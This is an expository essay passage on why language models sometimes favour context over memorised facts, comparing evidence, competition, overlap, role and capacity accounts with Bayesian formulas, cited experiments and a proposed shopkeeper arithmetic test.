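The software around an autoregressive model can let it try again after a mistake. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic had published in September. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. The checker would have rejected the proof if a single step had been invalid, so the result is hard to reconcile with the argument that small error rates must ruin any long output.

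A proof checker is an ordinary program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. When it rejects a step, an agent can rewrite that part of the file. The agent's context may still contain the failed attempt, but the proof needn't, so the model's inability to delete tokens it has already written matters much less.

Splitting the work between agents helps in other ways. An agent can work on one lemma (a smaller result used in the main proof) without reading all the failed attempts at other lemmas, which should limit self-conditioning. It can also rely on another agent's lemma once the checker has accepted it. Thousands of written steps also provide far more computation than a single pass through the network.

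The proof is therefore evidence about a whole system and doesn't show that a model on its own rarely makes mistakes. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the agents didn't need to discover one from scratch. Laboratories don't publish the full architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't be sure how closely these models match the simple left-to-right transformer that the theory describes.

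Fiction has nothing like a proof checker. A program could check that Tom the cat eats four carrots a day, but not that the ending of his story is both surprising and inevitable. Elkins adds that the same model can produce very different fiction depending on the prompt and the working method, so some apparent limits of the architecture may come from how people use the model.

### The same mistakes without a transformer

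People also tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, even though they can reread the premises, cross out an answer and take as long as they like. In the peanut stories, averaging word vectors, a method with no layers or attention, was enough to make "in love" fit better than "salted".

So neither effect requires a transformer or left-to-right writing. That makes the architecture less likely to be the main cause of either, though different systems can make the same mistake for different reasons.

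Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma would be a good pair for testing this directly, because they share most of their training but generate text differently. If both accepted the same invalid arguments and made the same mistakes about vegetarian cats, left-to-right generation would be an unlikely cause. The comparisons with diffusion models described here used puzzles and standard benchmarks, so they didn't test for these errors.

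Path-finding is a better case for blaming how models learn. A person who sees the star-shaped graph on paper can trace the path from the goal back to the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models could learn the same procedure when trained to write the path backwards, but ordinary next-token training on the forward path gave them an easier way to predict most of the tokens.

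## Which explanation best predicts when context wins?

The most precise predictions so far come from treating the context as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. But their success doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a quite different one leads to almost the same formula.

At least five explanations are in play. Each makes a prediction that could turn out wrong:

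- *Evidence.* The model infers which kind of text it is continuing, and each statement in the context counts for or against each possibility. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed this for prompts made of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extended it to steering. On this account, uninformative text shouldn't change the answer.
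- *Competition.* The remembered answer and the one in the context each have a score, and the higher score wins. This is the usual explanation for what happens when researchers change a few attention heads. It predicts that familiar facts resist contradiction better than obscure ones.
- *Overlap.* Models represent logical validity and believability in similar ways and so mix them up, as Bertolazzi and colleagues argue. It predicts that the bias changes only when the overlap does.
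- *Role.* The model answers as whatever character the context gives it, which is the view Lampinen and colleagues favour. It predicts that a character's claims lose their hold once the role has clearly ended.
- *Capacity.* The model falls back on familiar associations, or on whatever the story suggests, when a problem needs more computation than it can do. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, explain errors on complicated sentences in this way. It predicts more bias on harder problems and less after reasoning.

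### Adding up the evidence

Xie and colleagues' theory (this is a different Xie from the one whose study used invented passages about France) starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that recognises a biography can better predict what comes next. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, the model can infer that the text pairs names with nationalities and continue with "Polish".

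The same idea applies to the vegetarian cats. Let S be the possibility that the text describes a world where cats eat only plants, R the possibility that it describes the ordinary world, and x the statements x₁, x₂ and so on in the context. By Bayes' rule,

P(S | x) = P(x | S) · P(S) / P(x)

The same holds for R. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(x):

P(S | x) / P(R | x) = [P(S) / P(R)] · [P(x | S) / P(x | R)]

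The chain rule splits the last fraction into one factor for each statement, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(S | x) / P(R | x)] = log [P(S) / P(R)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | S, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / P(xᵢ | R, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

The left side is the *log posterior odds*, or how strongly the model favours the vegetarian world after reading the text. The first term on the right is the *log prior odds*, which depend on how common such texts were in training. Each term in the sum is a *log likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better a statement fits one world than the other.

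Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and the story consists of independent sentences that are each ten times as likely in the vegetarian world. The odds are 1 to 100 (about 1%) after one sentence, 1 to 10 (9%) after two, even (50%) after three, and 10 to 1 (91%) after four. Each sentence multiplies the odds by ten, but most of the change in probability comes from the third and fourth. A story could therefore seem to have no effect at first and then suddenly override the prior.

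The sentences have to be independent. If the second just repeats the first, it is about equally likely in either world, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it adds almost no evidence.

The formula covers only how a model decides which world it is in, and not the separate problem of working out what follows there.

Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference can emerge from ordinary next-token training, under strong assumptions. The model has to fit its training text perfectly, and each training document has to come from a *hidden Markov model*, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each one. The main difficulty in the proof is that prompts don't resemble the training text, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". With enough examples, the model's predictions still become as good as possible, provided that each example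 reveals more about the pattern than these jumps obscure.

They also trained small transformers and an older type of network on artificial text of this kind, and both learned from examples in the prompt. Larger models learned better from these examples, even when they predicted the training text only as well as smaller ones. The theory doesn't explain this advantage, because it concerns only the training text.

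### How well does the formula fit?

Bigelow and colleagues tested a version of the formula on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant says whether it would make various statements, always answering as, for instance, a narcissist or a psychopath would. "Yes" was the right answer for the character half the time, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating one word. They also steered the model toward or away from the character. Their formula is

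log odds = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ + am

N is the number of exchanges, m is the strength of the steering, and b is the log prior odds. The constant γ determines how much the exchanges count, and a determines how much the steering counts. If α is zero, every exchange counts equally, and if it is between 0 and 1, later ones count for less. In the cat example, if the first sentence multiplies the odds by 10 and α is 0.5, the odds are even after nine sentences instead of three.

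Across five personality types, predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths not used to fit the formula. The formula also predicted how many exchanges it would take for the character's answer to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. The results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, though the second correlation was lower for Qwen (0.91). On a test with flipped labels for financial news, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with Llama's behaviour.

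Those impressive numbers are easier to achieve than they sound. The researchers left out only about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, so they mostly tested how well the formula fills gaps in a smooth curve. They fitted it to averages over 100 random sets of exchanges, and it may do much worse on a single prompt. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers toward chance.

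The larger problem is that the competition account predicts the same kind of curve. The log odds of two tokens are the difference between their scores, so if every exchange adds a little to the score of the character's answer, Bigelow and colleagues' formula follows without any assumptions about belief or evidence. The evidence account adds a claim about where the formula's constants come from. The prior should reflect the training text, and the weight of each exchange should reflect how well it fits the character. Bigelow and colleagues chose the values that fitted best, so they didn't test this claim.

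There is also evidence that models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes earlier work which found that models violate the *martingale property*. Suppose the order of the examples in a prompt doesn't matter, and a model gives a 70% chance that the next label is "positive". If the model generates the next label and adds it to the prompt, its forecast for the following label should still be 70% on average, because the first forecast should already account for any predictable change. Models that fail this test can still behave roughly as the formula predicts, but they don't follow it exactly.

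### Different levels of description

The accounts are partly compatible because they describe different things. The evidence account describes what a model calculates, the competition account describes how the network might carry out that calculation, and the role account describes what the model is inferring. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, for example, the possibilities are characters, so inferring the kind of text is the same as taking on a role.

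The overlap and capacity accounts explain why a model might draw poor inferences. The overlap account covers only judgements about arguments. The capacity account could apply to any task, but it has to be combined with another account, because a lack of computation doesn't determine which wrong answer a model gives.

The table shows what each account implies about five changes. Some entries are inferences from an account's central claim, since its supporters haven't addressed every case.

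| Change | Evidence | Competition | Overlap | Role | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Depends on the amount of evidence | Depends on which signal grows more | Depends on the overlap | Better role-playing | Less bias |
| More reasoning | Depends on what the reasoning adds | Depends on what the reasoning adds | No change if the overlap stays the same | Reasoning stays in character | Less bias |
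| More familiar fact | More evidence needed | Memory wins more often | No clear prediction | Little effect if the role is clear | No clear prediction |
| Label of "fiction" | Story wins only inside the fiction | Little effect | No clear prediction | Story wins only inside the fiction | No clear prediction |
| Longer context | Only informative text matters | Repetition helps the context | No clear prediction | Role grows firmer while it lasts | More bias if the problem gets harder |

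### Model size and familiar facts

The results on model size look contradictory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models answered from memory more often than smaller ones when a prompt contained one false sentence. The correlation between size and answering from memory ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across six topics. But Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B took on a character after a few exchanges, while smaller models often needed more.

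The evidence formula can accommodate both results if larger models have stronger priors and each statement also shifts them more. In an invented example, a small model starts with log odds of −2 and gains 0.5 per statement, while a large one starts at −4 and gains 2. After one statement, the small model is at −1.5 and the large one at −2, so the large one is further from switching. After three, they are at −0.5 and +2, and only the large one has switched. But this explains the results after the fact, and the competition account can explain them the same way.

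Model size predicts belief bias poorly. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured the gap in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and intuition agree and those where they conflict. The gap was 12.9 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B, the opposite of what the capacity account implies. It was 0.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B, so training may matter more than size.

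Both the evidence and competition accounts predict that familiar facts are harder to override. Jeripity Venkata found this pattern once a model's own answer was in the conversation, and also when the prompt told models to use their own knowledge. With that prompt, Llama 4 Maverick still followed the false sentence on 55.9% of the least popular questions, but only 27.3% of the most popular. When the prompt told models to use only the document, familiarity made almost no difference. The role account explains this, since a model acting as a reader of the document would not use its memory. The evidence account can explain it too, because an explicit instruction is very strong evidence about what should come next.

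### Labels and length

The evidence and role accounts both predict that a label such as "this is a science-fiction story" should matter a great deal. The label makes strange events more likely within the story and irrelevant to later questions about the real world. Lampinen and colleagues found that openly fictional stories barely moved the factuality direction, while role-play reversed it for the topic under discussion. These results fit both accounts, but not a simple version of competition, in which the words of a claim should have much the same influence whether or not the text says it is fiction.

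The opposite day result slightly favors the evidence account over the role account. Announcing the game greatly weakened the separation between true and false answers, and the two examples that followed reversed it. A role that switched on all at once wouldn't produce this gradual change, but the role account doesn't require a sudden switch.

The evidence account has more difficulty explaining the effects of length. Some of Fouilhé and colleagues' results do support it. When they added true statements about the capitals of other countries, nearly all the Pythia models became less likely to follow the false one, as the account predicts if the additions suggest an ordinary factual text. But an exact copy of the false sentence, which should add little evidence, had a huge effect. Irrelevant prose about plant cells also had a huge effect. Pythia-2.8B followed the false claim about 93% of the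 time when this prose came between the claim and the question, but 41% of the time when the prose came first and the claim was right before the question.

None of the five accounts predicts that drop. If anything, the most recent statement should have the most influence. Jeripity Venkata also cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which a passage placed before a question made models disregard their learned answer in over 60% of cases, even if the passage was irrelevant. A defender of the evidence account could reply that any passage makes the prompt look like a reading exercise, but with enough replies of this kind the account would no longer make predictions, because it would fit any result.

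### Does more thinking help?

Madhusudan and colleagues' results seem at first to fit the capacity account well. They asked models about sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with up to six nested clauses. Half of the sentences described plausible events and half implausible ones. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Plausibility made little difference with one or two clauses, but a gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences appeared at three and exceeded nine percentage points at six.

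That is roughly what we would expect if models rely on plausibility only when they lose track of the grammar. But the plausible and implausible sentences also differed in other ways. GPT-4 wrote most of the plausible sentences, while a program produced the implausible ones by giving each noun another noun's verbs. Some of these verbs were unusual, such as "echolocated", and a string of them may be harder to follow. The capacity account also doesn't explain why plausibility hurt performance on questions about the consequences of an action.

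A cleaner test would use one type of problem in several sizes and several settings. Duchnowski and colleagues already have such data for graph-colouring problems with four to nine nodes. If the capacity account is right, the cover stories should hurt performance more as the graphs grow, at least until the problems are too hard in any wording.

Reasoning has mixed effects. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment, a chain of thought reduced belief bias without reducing the overlap, which supports the capacity account and counts against overlap as a full explanation. But Qwen3-Next 80B, a reasoning model, still had a 28-point gap in the 2025 comparison of syllogisms.

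*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the effect of thinking time more directly. The study used 30 management decisions, each in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant detail that tends to bias people. It tested six biases, including *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Kraishan gave four reasoning models limits of up to 8,192 thinking tokens and recorded how many they used. None became reliably less biased as it thought more, and the reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly.

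This counts against the simple idea that thinking removes whatever bias the context introduces. It is weaker evidence against the capacity account, because a management decision, unlike a long sum, has no procedure that a model could complete with more computation. The amount of thinking also varied less than the limits suggest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average at every limit above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620.

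Telling the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five problems that tested for it. Five problems are too few to rule out chance, but the result suggests that the content of the reasoning may matter more than its length.

Longer reasoning could even make a bias worse. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses a language model's chain of thought as a model of *motivated reasoning* in people. In one example, someone whose political identity depends on believing that gun control works examines data that might show otherwise. The identity shapes the first step and all the later ones, so a longer chain only produces a more elaborate defence. The example illustrates a theory and doesn't measure how often this happens. But it implies that, under the role account, longer reasoning in character should preserve or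 strengthen the character's mistakes, which is the opposite of what the capacity account predicts.

### A shopkeeper who can't add

One experiment could separate the evidence, role and capacity accounts. Suppose a story has a shopkeeper whose totals are always one too high and a customer who always adds correctly. After several sales, the model has to supply the customer's total for a new one. Researchers would measure

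log p(one too high) − log p(correct)

A model that is just bad at arithmetic would make errors of all sizes, so a rise in this one error would suggest that the story caused it. A control version in which the shopkeeper adds correctly would show how often the model makes the error anyway.

The researchers would vary the number of wrong totals in the story, using neutral sentences to keep its length the same, and the number of prices in the final sale. They would also run each version with and without written reasoning. In the simplest form of the evidence account, every wrong total is a sign that sums in this text come out one too high, so the customer's errors should become more likely with each one, even if the final sale has only two prices. On the role account, the customer should stay accurate however often the shopkeeper is wrong. On the capacity account, the customer should make the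 shopkeeper's error only when the list of prices is long and the model doesn't write out a running total.

The researchers could then ask the model to reason in the shopkeeper's voice and give the shopkeeper's total. The role account predicts a total that is one too high, however long the reasoning.

A more flexible evidence account could explain why the customer adds correctly by allowing that only the shopkeeper adds wrongly. To keep this account from explaining every result, the researchers should measure its constants before the main test. They could begin the story with a sentence saying that the shopkeeper's totals are always one too high, or that they are always right, and record the probability the model assigns to each later sale under each opening. Those probabilities give the likelihood ratios, and the model's answers after a story with no wrong totals give the prior. The formula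 would then predict the whole curve without fitting any constants to it, which would test the claim that Bigelow and colleagues' experiment left open.
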